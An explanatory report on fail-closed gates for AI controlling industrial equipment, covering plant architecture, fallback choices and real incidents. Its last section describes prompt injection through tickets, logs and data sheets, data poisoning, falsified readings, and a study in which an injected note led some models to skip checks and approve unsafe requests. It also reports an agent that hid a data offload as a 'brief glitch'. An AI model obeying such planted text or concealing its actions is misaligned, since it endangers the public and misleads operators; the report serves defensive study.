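# Fail-closed design for AI control of operational technology: the IT/OT boundary, IEC 62443, NERC CIP and safety integrity levels

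## Industrial control systems, the IT/OT boundary and the roles given to AI

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the breakers of a power grid or the valves of a chemical plant. Information technology (IT) handles business data such as invoices and email. For a long time, industrial control systems (ICS), the main kind of OT, were isolated from IT and ran on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols. According to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, cheap Ethernet and internet-protocol devices then replaced much of that equipment, and companies connected their plants to their offices. The IT/OT boundary consists of the connections through which data or commands now pass between the two sides.

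AI is used on both sides of the IT/OT boundary. Some systems advise the people who run the equipment, and others send commands directly to the equipment. Fail-closed design blocks commands from crossing the boundary if they are late, doubtful or unverifiable. Whether blocking a command is safe depends on what the equipment does next, and judging that requires some knowledge of how a plant works.

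### One reading up, one command down

A drinking water plant may add caustic soda (sodium hydroxide) to raise the water's pH. Water with too little caustic corrodes pipes, and water with far too much injures the people who drink it. A probe in the pipe measures the pH, and a meter measures how fast the pump delivers caustic. Both send their readings to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer in a cabinet near the pump. The PLC compares the measured pump rate with a target value, the setpoint, and speeds up or slows down the motor until the two match. This combination of sensor, controller and actuator is called a control loop. It needs no human and no network beyond the site, and NIST gives cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

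The pH reading also goes to a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which lets operators watch and command equipment from one place, often over long distances. The SCADA server polls the PLC at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and shows the reading on the operator's screen. A database called a historian stores the reading, and site systems such as maintenance planning use the stored data. A copy also goes to the business network, where staff may use it to decide when to order more caustic.

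A command takes the opposite route. An operator who thinks the water needs more caustic enters a new pump rate on the screen. The SCADA server sends it to the PLC as a setpoint, and the PLC drives the motor to match. An AI can control the pump in the same way, by changing the setpoint.

Control engineers have long nested loops like this, with a slow loop supplying the setpoint for a fast one, but the slow loop may now run on an office network or in a cloud data centre, several networks away from the pump. ISA (2025), the professional society for automation, took the position that real-time closed-loop control should remain at or near the physical process. A plant can follow this and still use a remote AI if the PLC runs the fast loop and can continue with its last good setpoint when the AI stops sending new ones.

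### The Purdue levels and the buffer network

The Purdue model is the usual way to describe a plant's systems. It arranges them in levels from 0, the physical equipment, to 5, the company at large. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, used the model in their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, written with agencies from five other countries. The table lists the guidance's examples of AI uses beside the water plant's equipment.

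| Purdue level | In the water plant | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | pH probe, flow meter, pump | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA server, operator's screen | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
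| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historian, maintenance planning | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Purchasing, planning, email | Language models and AI agents for business workflows; analysis of OT data together with IT data |

Predictive machine learning is the main form of AI at Levels 0 to 3. Large language models are typically used at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies' list of established and potential uses has no entry in which an AI on the business network changes a setpoint.

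A well-built plant has a buffer network, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between Levels 3 and 4, and neither side connects straight through it. The historian copies its readings to a server in the DMZ, and business systems fetch them from there. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so a Level 4 machine cannot connect directly to anything at Levels 2, 1 or 0. (NIST began revising its guide in January 2026 with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*.) IEC 62443, the international standard for industrial security, describes the same idea in terms of zones and the conduits between them.

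Some plants also install a unidirectional gateway, or data diode, which passes traffic in only one direction. If the diode points outward, an AI on the business side can read every value in the historian but cannot change any. CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise prefer designs that push data out of OT without giving the AI persistent access inward. With this setup, an office AI's commands cannot reach the pump unless someone builds a route for them. The gate, the component that decides whether each command may pass, belongs on that route, and every command must go through it.

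### Why OT has different priorities

IT staff can reboot an office server when it malfunctions, but many physical processes run continuously, and NIST notes that OT operators often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. A two-second delay rarely matters for an email, but it can make a control signal out of date. OT also puts human safety first, followed by protection of the process, whereas IT security starts with the confidentiality and integrity of data.

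OT equipment is harder to secure because much of it is old. NIST gives typical lifetimes of three to five years for IT components and 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, for OT. Older controllers may lack encryption, error logging or even password protection, and may not have the computing power to support them. An engineer who wants to check the commands reaching such a PLC usually has to do so in a separate device placed in front of it.

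That device can itself do harm, because it adds delay, can break down, and can block an emergency action if it stands between the operator and the pump. NIST asks for strict control of access to OT that does not hamper people at their consoles, and it states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

For the same safety reasons, many hazardous plants have two control systems. The basic process control system, which in the water plant is the PLC and SCADA, keeps the process running. A safety instrumented system (SIS) intervenes only when a measurement crosses a preset limit, bringing the process to a safe state. It consists of one or more safety functions, each with sensors, a logic unit and a final element such as a valve or a power cut-off.

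Engineers keep the safety instrumented system (SIS) separate from the control system so that a single fault doesn't disable both. Suppose the pH probe drifts and reads too low. An operator or controller that trusts it adds more caustic, and the real pH climbs. A safety function that relied on the same probe would receive the same false reading and fail to act. With its own probe, logic and means of stopping the pump, the SIS can still act when the control system's probe is wrong. Safety integrity levels, on a scale from 1 to 4, specify how dependable the SIS must be.

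The separation between control and safety systems has weakened somewhat. NIST describes the traditional SIS as physically and logically isolated from everything else, but some modern products combine control and safety and let the two communicate. That gives the operator a better view of the safety system, but also gives an intruder in the control system a possible way to reach it.

### Four roles for an AI

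What an AI can do to a plant depends first on what engineers have connected it to, so a weak model with a path to the programmable logic controller (PLC) can do more damage than a highly capable one behind a data diode.

In its most limited role, the AI only reads plant data. It produces forecasts, maintenance schedules or warnings of unusual behaviour, and nothing flows back toward the equipment.

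In AI decision support, the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out by hand. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026) gives an example from TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery, where an assistant made by Honeywell, Ford's own company, predicted possible alarms up to ten minutes ahead. Bad advice can cause an accident only if an operator acts on it.

The AI may also be allowed to write to the control system after approval. It prepares a command and a person releases it, perhaps with a single click. To the operator this feels much like taking advice, but it requires a network path that carries commands from the AI to the control system. An intruder who can forge the approval, or change the command after the click, can use that path without having to persuade anyone.

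Finally, the AI may send commands without asking for approval. Careful plant owners confine it to an envelope, which limits the values it may set, the size of each change and how often it may make changes.

The same AI can move between roles, as it did in the best-documented industrial case. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* describes a distillation column in Japan run by the chemical maker ENEOS Materials. The column's control system handled two valves poorly, so operators did much of the work. The automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, on a simulator of the column. Operators then entered the algorithm's suggestions themselves to see how the column responded. The algorithm took over the valves only after this step, and controlled them for 35 consecutive days in January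 and February 2022 with fallback procedures in place. ENEOS now uses it routinely. The chemical company Evonik and its partner Siemens plan a similar progression, from "observe/advisory modes" to closed-loop action within set safety boundaries.

ENEOS's algorithm is limited to one column and two valves. An AI agent, which chooses its own steps and carries them out with software tools, has a broader scope. Ford reports a pilot at the petrochemical company Borouge's Ruwais site in which a Honeywell agent identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight. CISA and ASD's ACSC are more cautious. They advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

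### How common each role is in 2026

This year's surveys mostly measured whether companies use AI, and seldom what they let it control. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) surveyed more than 175 decision-makers, of whom 45% reported broad deployment across several sites, 17% mature, scaled deployment, 23% early deployment, and 15% exploring or piloting. Every firm in the sample had annual revenue above $100 million, which excludes most small waterworks. Across all industries, Cisco found that 61% had AI in live operations and 20% had mature deployments, according to RCR Wireless (2026). These totals do not distinguish utilities that use AI to forecast demand from those that let it switch equipment.

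A Deloitte survey of manufacturing companies comes closest to breaking down AI use by role. Of the companies surveyed, 42% used machine learning, 40% used generative or agentic AI, and 18% used "physical AI" or closed-loop systems. The last figure only roughly indicates how many use AI that writes to equipment, since "physical AI" can also include robots.

Agents are rarer still, at least in OT cybersecurity, the one function for which there are numbers. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) presents a survey on AI in that function, sponsored by Nozomi and another security vendor. Among respondents, 5.0% had agentic AI in production and 16.2% had it in a pilot or proof of concept. The most common uses were detecting threats and watching networks, both reading roles. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect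 physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation, which a company needs to know before it can draw up an envelope.

Krans and Idzikowski, two engineers at a firm that builds control systems, think most industrial deployments of agents are still in the earliest phase, where the agent monitors and notifies and a person decides (*Agentic AI in OT*, 2026). A study for the equipment maker Schneider Electric seems to show more autonomy. Jenkins reports in *From 'automated' to 'autonomous'* that the 400 energy and chemicals executives surveyed rated their operations at 3.52 on average on a five-point scale of autonomy. Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate* places that score between technology that controls specific scenarios and true autonomy in selected situations. But the executives were grading their own companies, and the scale measures autonomy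 of any kind. Switching to a standby pump when the main one is about to fail earns a place near the top, and conventional automation can handle many such tasks.

Few dispute that AI is moving towards direct control of industrial systems. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, says companies are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, with some exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs the OT security company Dragos and has a commercial interest in raising the alarm. Cisco, which sells networking equipment, tells utilities that scaling AI requires a shift from "human-in-the-loop workflows to machine-to-machine decisioning".

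Water utilities are further behind in adopting AI. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 professionals, found AI adoption "almost nonexistent", though it covered asset maintenance rather than treatment control. The American Water Works Association's *State of the Water Industry Report* describes utilities as "cautiously exploring" AI. In at least one case, however, AI has adjusted a treatment process automatically. Rockwell Automation describes a pilot with the utility EMWD in which its AI-enabled control system adjusted the airflow to an aeration basin and cut it by as much as 31%.

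### The water plant in figures

The caustic pump is a harder case than an air blower because an overdose can hurt people. The plant and its figures are illustrative, and a real plant's limits would depend on its own water, pump and pipework.

The AI runs on the business network, at Level 4. It reads copies of the plant's data from the buffer network and proposes a rate for the caustic pump, which normally delivers 20 litres an hour. Depending on the AI's assigned role, either an operator approves each proposal or the AI writes the rate without approval. In both cases, the same envelope keeps the rate between 10 and 30 litres an hour and limits changes to 2 litres an hour every 15 minutes.

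The limits allow a proposal to go from 20 to 22. They reject a jump from 20 to 26 because the step is too large, even though 26 is a permitted rate. Going from 20 to the ceiling of 30 takes five steps, with an hour between the first and the last. The pauses give the water time to mix and reach the pH probe, so the effect of one change shows before the next. They also give the operator time to notice a run of increases that makes no sense.

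A separate SIS with its own pH probe cuts the power to the pump when the pH is too high. It takes no instructions from the AI, the gate or the SCADA system. NIST finds such systems mainly in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, so this waterworks is better equipped than many. However, the SIS does nothing if the pump delivers too little caustic or none. The envelope does not guarantee a sensible dose either. On a night when the plant treats half its usual volume of water, 30 litres an hour could be far too much and still be within every limit, and the operator or the SIS would then have to stop the pump.

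## What "fail-closed" means and when refusing a command is safe

The gate in front of the caustic pump will eventually fail to reach a decision. Its software may crash, a command may arrive ten minutes late, or a command's digital signature may not match. The plant's designers have to specify in advance what happens in each case.

A design is fail-closed if it refuses a command or connection whenever the gate fails or cannot determine whether to allow it. It is fail-open if it lets the command or connection through anyway. Some network security devices are fail-open on purpose. When the power fails, a relay inside the device joins its two ports so that traffic keeps flowing unchecked.

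Both terms describe what happens to the command, while "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" describe what happens to the process. Equipment is fail-safe if a failure brings the process to a safe state, a condition in which the hazard under consideration cannot develop. It is fail-operational if its essential function continues after a failure, usually because a second unit takes over. An airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational because the aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

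A fail-closed gate does not by itself make a plant fail-safe, though people often assume it does. Suppose the caustic pump is delivering 30 litres an hour on a quiet night, far too much, and the AI proposes 28. The gate's clock has failed, so the gate cannot confirm that the command is fresh and refuses it. The gate has failed closed, as its designers intended, but the overdose continues, and only the operator or the safety instrumented system (SIS) can now end it. CISA and its partner agencies make the same distinction in their guidance on AI in OT, where "safety" always means the physical safety of the plant and "security" means the protection of information and information systems.

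### Closed valves and closed breakers

The word "closed" causes confusion on site because a closed valve blocks flow, while a closed breaker conducts current. When a process engineer marks a valve "fail-closed", it means that a spring shuts the valve if it loses air pressure or power. This stops the dosing on a caustic line, but it would stop the cooling on a cooling-water line, so engineers often choose a valve that springs open there. To an electrician, a breaker that fails closed keeps the current flowing, possibly into a short circuit.

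A fail-closed gate can therefore control a fail-open valve without contradiction. Specifications avoid this confusion if they name the part and its action, as in "the gate refuses the command," "the valve shuts" or "the breaker opens."

"Fail-safe" also has a double history. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, lists design principles that security engineers still teach. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to deny access by default and specify the conditions that permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission will probably lock out a legitimate user, who will complain and get it fixed, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions lets somebody in, and nobody may notice. Their principle would now be called fail-closed. They were writing about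 shared computers, where a locked-out user mostly loses time.

The safety tradition is a century older. In William Robinson's railway track circuit of 1872, a battery sends current along the rails to a relay, which holds the signal at clear. A train's axles short-circuit the rails, the relay loses power, and the signal changes to danger. A flat battery or a broken rail has the same effect. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip", and many safety systems in chemical plants work this way. The water plant's SIS can keep a relay energised only while the pH is acceptable, so a cut wire also stops the pump.

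The principle has exceptions. Gas fire-suppression systems usually need power to act, because flooding a room with gas at every power cut would be dangerous. Many substation breakers also need power to open, because the coil that trips them runs on a battery. If the battery dies, the breaker stays closed. Designers therefore have to monitor the battery and the wiring, since a fault in either would otherwise go unnoticed until somebody needed the breaker to open.

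### Safe states run out

Railway engineers could rely on stopping as the safe response because a stopped train is usually safe. For many other processes, stopping protects against only one hazard, and only for a while.

Stopping the caustic pump rules out an overdose, but the water leaving the plant gradually becomes corrosive and begins to dissolve metal, including lead where old pipes contain it. If the treated-water tank holds eight hours' supply and mixes thoroughly, the undosed share of its water after t hours without caustic is 1 − e^(−t/8), or 22% after two hours and 63% after eight. The pH falls as that share rises, though not in proportion, and how fast depends on the water's chemistry. The operator has hours, perhaps most of a shift, to restore dosing.

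Stopping the whole plant instead would keep corrosive water out of the pipes. The town would then rely on water from its storage tanks. Once those ran low, the pipes would lose pressure and contaminated groundwater could seep in through leaks. The definition of a safe state therefore needs to include both the hazard it controls and a time limit.

### What the pump does after a refusal

When the gate refuses a command, the PLC still has to run the pump at some rate. Designers can choose from four common fallbacks.

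Holding the last value suits short interruptions, because the right value changes over time. If the link fails after the AI has raised the caustic pump to 28 litres an hour for high evening demand, the pump stays at that rate. By midnight the plant is treating half as much water, so each litre gets twice the dose. If the PLC also reads a flow meter on the water main, it can hold the ratio of caustic to water instead of the pump rate, which removes most of this problem.

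The PLC can also return to a default, here the usual 20 litres an hour. Engineers choose that figure in advance, without time pressure, but a default that suits the river in August may be wrong in January. Jumping straight from 12 to 20 litres an hour would also break the envelope's limit, which allows a change of 2 litres an hour every 15 minutes, so the PLC needs four changes over 45 minutes to return to the default.

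Local control is more adaptable. The PLC adjusts the pump using the plant's own pH probe, or an operator takes over at the screen. But if a false low reading from that probe made the AI request too much caustic, the gate's refusal achieves little, because the PLC uses the same reading and adds the caustic anyway.

Shutting down ends the risk of an overdose and starts the corrosion clock.

No single fallback would be right in both the first minute and the sixth hour, so a designer can put these in sequence. The PLC might hold the ratio for half an hour, then switch to local pH control, and stop the pump only if its probe and the SIS's probe disagree.

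The ranking changes with the equipment, as a comparison with a breaker, a cooling pump and a generator makes plain.

| Fallback | Grid breaker | Cooling pump | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | Stays as it is; fine until a fault occurs | Fine while the heat load is steady | Fine while supply and demand stay balanced |
| Return to a default | No one position suits every state of the grid | Full speed: wasteful, but it cools | A preset output, which may not be what the grid needs |
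| Local control | A protection relay opens it on a fault | A temperature controller sets the speed | A governor adjusts output to the grid's frequency |
| Shut down | Cuts off customers and may overload other lines | Usually the worst choice | Protects the machine and removes supply |

Whether the gate can safely refuse a breaker command depends largely on the command. Refusing to close the breaker leaves the line dead, which inconveniences customers but may save a repair crew still working on it. Refusing to open it during a short circuit could destroy equipment, so a protection relay beside the breaker opens it automatically within a fraction of a second.

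In August 2006, two pumps that recirculate cooling water failed at unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, and the reactor shut down. Investigators found that a flood of data traffic on the control network had locked up the pumps' controllers, as the journalist Brian Krebs reported in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (2008).

For generators, the most important factor is how many fall back at once. A grid can normally absorb the loss of one. If a hundred sites use the same gate software with the same "shut down on doubt" rule, a single bad update could disconnect them all together.

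### The argument for refusing on doubt

The case for fail-closed design is that refusing a doubtful command can do less expected damage than passing it. Let p be the probability that the command is harmful, D the damage from passing a harmful command, and R the damage from refusing a good one. Refusing does less expected damage when p × D > (1 − p) × R, or equivalently when p > R / (R + D).

For a small adjustment to the caustic rate, R is tiny. If a bad command would do 99 times as much damage as a missed good one, the gate should refuse at anything above a 1% chance of harm. An emergency stop reverses the ratio, and the gate should then let the command through unless it is 99% certain to be harmful. Nobody can measure these quantities so finely in a real plant, but the formula explains why a single rule can't serve both commands. "When in doubt, refuse" is good policy only where R is small,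 and R stays small on four conditions:

1. The process is safe without the command.
2. Someone notices the refusal.
3. A fallback exists.
4. Shutdown and emergency commands do not depend on the gate.

Refusing a command can be unsafe when the process needs it. In June 1999, a fuel pipeline ruptured in Bellingham, Washington, killing two children and an 18-year-old. According to Krebs, a computer failure just before the accident had locked out the control room, and technicians could not relieve the pressure. No gate was involved, but one that blocked the same command would have had the same effect. The gated route should therefore carry only commands that the process can do without. An AI on the business network may fine-tune the caustic dose, but any command that the plant needs within minutes should come from inside the control network. This restriction gives up some of the AI's potential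 benefit, because the AI can never rescue a process in trouble. It can also be unclear which commands the process can do without, since an adjustment that can wait an hour on a dry day may be urgent after a storm has changed the river.

The second condition was easy to meet in the systems Saltzer and Schroeder described, because a person who was wrongly refused would complain. Software may just try again. The gate could reject the AI's proposals every 15 minutes all night while the screen shows a steady, normal-looking pump rate. Engineers can make refusals raise an alarm, and can add a watchdog timer to the PLC that starts the fallback if no valid message arrives within a set period. However, CISA lists false alarms from AI among the causes of needless downtime and distracted operators, and an alarm for every rejected message would add to the problem. Logging single refusals and raising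 an alarm on a run of them is a reasonable compromise, although a run may also mean that an attacker is deliberately provoking refusals.

Fallbacks tend to decay when they aren't used. The default dosing rate goes out of date, the spare probe drifts, and the only operator who can dose by hand retires. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment manually. The usual remedy is to switch the AI off on a schedule and run the plant on the fallback. A drill in calm conditions is limited evidence of how the fallback would work during a storm with staff off sick, but it does reveal faults such as a dead probe.

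The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. A crashed gate blocks any emergency stop routed through it, but routing the stop around the gate leaves an unguarded route into the plant's controls, and a stop command can itself be an attack. At a staffed site, a physical button and a separately wired SIS solve most of this problem, since neither accepts messages from a network. An unstaffed site, such as a wind farm's substation, may have nobody within an hour's drive, so the grid operator needs a remote way to disconnect it, with its own authentication and backup. The objection partly holds for these sites, because engineers can restrict the second route but an attacker might still get in through it.

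### Hatch: a shutdown that nobody commanded

On 7 March 2008, unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia was running at full power when an engineer updated a computer on the business network that collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's control systems. The engineer did not know that the new software also synchronised data in the other direction. Krebs reported that rebooting the computer reset the data on the control system, and that the unit shut down for 48 hours.

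According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), the reactor lost its feedwater, the water pumped back into it to be boiled again, at 2:46 in the afternoon. It shut down automatically when the water level inside dropped to 3 inches above the instruments' zero mark. The level kept falling, and at 35 inches below zero two emergency systems started injecting water. The level fell to about 60 inches below zero before they restored it. The top of the fuel is at about 150 inches below zero. One of the two systems ran unsteadily until the crew took manual control.

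The two accounts differ on whether the water level actually fell. Krebs, citing a report filed with the regulator, wrote that the safety systems misread missing data as a drop in cooling water. The regulator's notice describes a real drop, and emergency systems do not refill a vessel that is already full. Staff filed the notice within three hours of the event, before anyone had established the cause. Both accounts could be largely right if the reset disturbed the equipment that supplies the feedwater, but the notice is the more reliable source on the water level.

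Hatch's safety systems worked as designed, and the reactor reached a safe state. But that state depended on emergency injection, a crew able to steady the reactor by hand, and continued cooling, because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops. Joe Weiss, a control-system consultant whom Krebs interviewed, said every automatic shutdown "challenges" the safety systems, and put the cost of replacement power at about $1 million a day.

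No one at Hatch sent a command. A routine copy of data flowed the wrong way and had the same effect as a command, so a gate that examined only commands would have missed it. A data diode that only let data out would have stopped it. Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, had already discovered the two-way link while looking for vulnerabilities but had not yet fixed it. Afterwards, its engineers physically removed every network connection between the affected servers.

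### Colonial: closing the connection and the pipeline

Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, a Colonial Pipeline employee found a ransom note on the company's IT network. Criminals had encrypted Colonial's business computers. The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told Congress that a control-centre supervisor then ordered the whole pipeline shut down, to help stop the malware spreading to the OT network "if it had not already". Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and by 6:10 had confirmed that all 5,500 miles were shut.

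People at Colonial shut down the company's pipeline because they were in doubt, although nobody had shown that the attackers could operate a valve. A stopped pipeline is close to an ideal safe state for the hazards that pipeline engineers worry about, such as spills and bursts, and Colonial reached that state in 15 minutes.

The shutdown disrupted fuel supplies downstream, because Colonial carried nearly half of the fuel that the East Coast used, more than 100 million gallons a day. At the hearing printed in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), Senator Rob Portman described panic buying, soaring prices and filling stations that ran dry. He still called disconnecting the operational systems "an appropriate response", and it may well have been, given what the supervisor knew at five in the morning. But the company stopped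 the process as well as refusing the connection. It is better to close the connection and keep the fuel moving, which an operator can do if it has practised running its control network cut off from the office.

### Poland: generation without control

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. They broke in through internet-facing firewalls and disabled the controllers that link each farm to the regional grid operator. In many cases they loaded corrupted firmware that made the controller reboot endlessly. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by the country's computer emergency team, states that the farms lost communication and remote control but kept generating electricity.

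The effect on the farms was much like that of a gate that refuses every command. They carried on under local control, and the grid stayed stable. CERT Polska adds that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped producing. That result depends on the conditions of the day and the number of sites. OMICRON, which sells security products to grid operators, points out in *Escalation of Cyber Sabotage* that operators sometimes need such plants to cut their output or disconnect quickly. On a windy day with too much power on the lines, 30 farms that keep generating and accept no commands would add to the excess.

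The attack also supports Saltzer and Schroeder's point about defaults. Some of the controllers could check the digital signature on new firmware and reject forgeries, but this feature was off by default and nobody had turned it on. Even if it had been on, a known flaw would have let attackers bypass the check. Many of the devices also still had their factory passwords.

Generation did stop at another site. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The attackers reached it from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the regional grid operator used to communicate with its sites. The operator required its traffic with the wind farm's controller to use a restricted serial link, and the farm complied. But the router carrying that link was also connected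 to the farm's ordinary network, and no rule covered the router's administration page. The attackers got in that way. The private network allowed any device to contact any other, and at the heat plant the attackers found a controller that still had its default password.

According to the plant's staff, the attackers put several PLCs into STOP mode and set a password that prevented anyone from restarting them. The steam turbine and the plant's water treatment shut down. The operators reset the PLCs to factory settings and reloaded saved copies of the control logic, which kept the outage short but erased the logs. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

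The operators saw at once that the turbine had stopped. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so the company wrongly assumed one of them had made an error and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks. Recovery work began at about 7:30 in the morning, and the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10.

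## How AI decision support changes the threats to SCADA systems

On 23 December 2015, staff at a Ukrainian electricity distributor saw the cursor on a control-room screen move without anyone touching the mouse and open one breaker after another. Intruders had stolen staff credentials months earlier and were now issuing commands remotely through the control software, as an operator would. They cut power to about 225,000 customers of three companies. They also overwrote the firmware in devices that relay commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not close the breakers. Crews had to drive out and close them by hand, which took up to six hours. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway, who analysed the attack in 2016 for the SANS Institute and the US electricity industry, concluded that the intruders used malware to gain access but caused the outage by operating the control software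 themselves.

In the attack on Ukraine's power grid, the breakers received valid commands and had no way to verify who sent them. Without AI, the basic threat to SCADA is an attacker who can send such commands. The attacker needs a way into the control network, an operator's session or credentials, and enough knowledge of the plant to choose a harmful command. A gate on an AI's route into the plant would not have helped in Ukraine, because the commands came from operators' workstations inside the boundary.

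AI decision support leaves that route open and makes some of the attacker's requirements easier to meet. An attacker may be able to use a sentence in a document instead of a stolen session, and an AI may supply the knowledge the attack requires.

### Text that works as an instruction

SCADA messages carry numbers and codes in fixed formats, so even a false pH reading can't contain an order. A language model reads free text and can't reliably distinguish information from instructions it should follow. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, putting instructions into material that the model will read as it works. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in power systems, describes natural-language evidence as a new control channel, which turns prompt injection into a question of where an order came from.

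The AI in the water plant might use maintenance tickets to determine which instruments are reliable. A ticket saying that the pH probe reads low and dosing should be reduced until Friday could be a technician's genuine note or a fake planted by an attacker. A filter for suspicious phrases won't tell them apart, because the genuine note also contains an instruction. The same view underlies *TwinGridShield* (2026), which presents a gate for AI agents on a simulated grid. The paper models four kinds of injected text, including a tampered operating procedure that the agent looks up. The gate ignores the wording and evaluates each command by its predicted physical effect.

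*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers an attacker whose only access is sending traffic to a company's public servers. The servers log the traffic, and an AI that assists the security staff, but cannot run commands, reads the logs. The attacker plants text in the traffic, hoping the AI will label an attack harmless or leave it out of a summary, so that staff respond late or not at all. The paper's setting is office security. SCADA alarms give an outsider less room to plant text because most of them come from a fixed list of messages, but tickets, emails and suppliers' documents can contain any text.

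An AI can also copy a false statement from one document into another. Many industrial uses of language models consist of writing new documents from existing technical ones, and *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found no earlier research on how targeted injection might affect the results. If an attacker put a false maximum rate for the caustic pump in a supplier's data sheet, and an AI copied it into the document engineers use to draw up the envelope, the gate would enforce the attacker's limit.

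### False data that passes the checks

An attacker can falsify numbers instead of text. One way is data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from. In a plant, that data often comes from the historian, so anyone who alters stored readings, or feeds in slightly wrong ones for long enough, changes what the model treats as normal. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed, after studying the question with the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic.

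Falsifying live readings works faster than corrupting training data, because the model does not have to be retrained first. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated a local power network with 26 solar installations. Software asked to let some of them export more power, and a gate used a computer model of the network to check whether each request would keep the voltage within 5% of its nominal value. The simulated attacker could falsify only the readings that the solar units sent through their cloud service. The gate would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests without the attack, but it approved 95% of them under attack, even though it ran standard tests for bad data. In one version of the attack, the largest change to any reported voltage was typically about half a percent.

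The gate used the same readings as the software that made the requests, so their agreement did not show that a request was safe. Xia deliberately made the test hard by setting every request close to the limit and assuming the attacker knew the operator's network model and measurements. But ordinary mistakes also led the gate to approve unsafe requests. When the records listed a solar unit on the wrong one of the network's three phases, the gate approved 42% of them with no attacker involved.

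Xia then had three Claude models decide on the requests. They did better than the gate because they could also read customers' electricity meters, which the attacker could not touch. They read the meters in at least 89% of runs, and none approved an unsafe request in full. Next, Xia added a one-sentence note that claimed to be from the company managing the solar units and said verification was not required. Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model, approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus 5.5 approved none. Three failures in 87 is a small number to generalise from, but nothing required the models to check the meters, and the note was enough to stop some of them from doing so.

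The water plant has the same weakness if the AI, the gate and the operator all rely on one pH probe.

### Borrowed credentials, pooled data and outside suppliers

An AI that is allowed to write to the control system has its own valid credentials, and anyone who can send it a request may be able to use them. Computer scientists call such a program a "confused deputy". For example, a contractor at a waterworks might be allowed to file tickets but have no SCADA account. If the AI turns tickets into setpoint changes, the contractor can change the pump rate by filing a ticket, and the SCADA log will show only the AI's account.

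Forging a request can be very easy. In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a home-automation system in which three AI agents controlled lamps and switches by passing messages through a shared server. The server accepted commands with no sender, commands with a false sender and replayed commands. Most plants protect their networks better than a house does, but many older controllers check commands no more thoroughly than this server did.

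An AI also becomes more useful as it reads more plant data, such as pump rates, chemical stocks, maintenance plans and network drawings. Plants usually keep such data in separate zones with different protection. Zhang and colleagues predict that agents will cross zone boundaries to gather information, and that more useful agents will do so more. An attacker who breaks into the combined store can then steal data that used to require several break-ins. A data diode does not prevent this, because the data has already left its original zones.

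Models can also go wrong without an attack. A model trained on ten years of river water data to predict the caustic dose will get worse if a new reservoir upstream changes the water. Engineers call this drift, and it is hard to spot because each day's advice looks much like the previous day's.

An outside supplier's model may change suddenly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, under the same name, completed a hacking test that the earlier version had failed. Suppliers may also switch models in the middle of a conversation. According to Anthropic, when a filter flags a request to its public model Fable 5.1 as a possible cyber risk, the older Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. A plant engineer who asks about a suspicious controller could therefore get an answer from a model that the plant never tested.

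Zhan and colleagues triggered a similar switch on purpose. They gave an agent running on a phone more sensor data than its local model could handle, and the agent's software sent the work to an outside cloud service without notifying anyone. The agent mentioned only a "brief glitch". Operators of a plant with such a setup might wrongly believe that its data never leaves the site.

### Agents that go past their task

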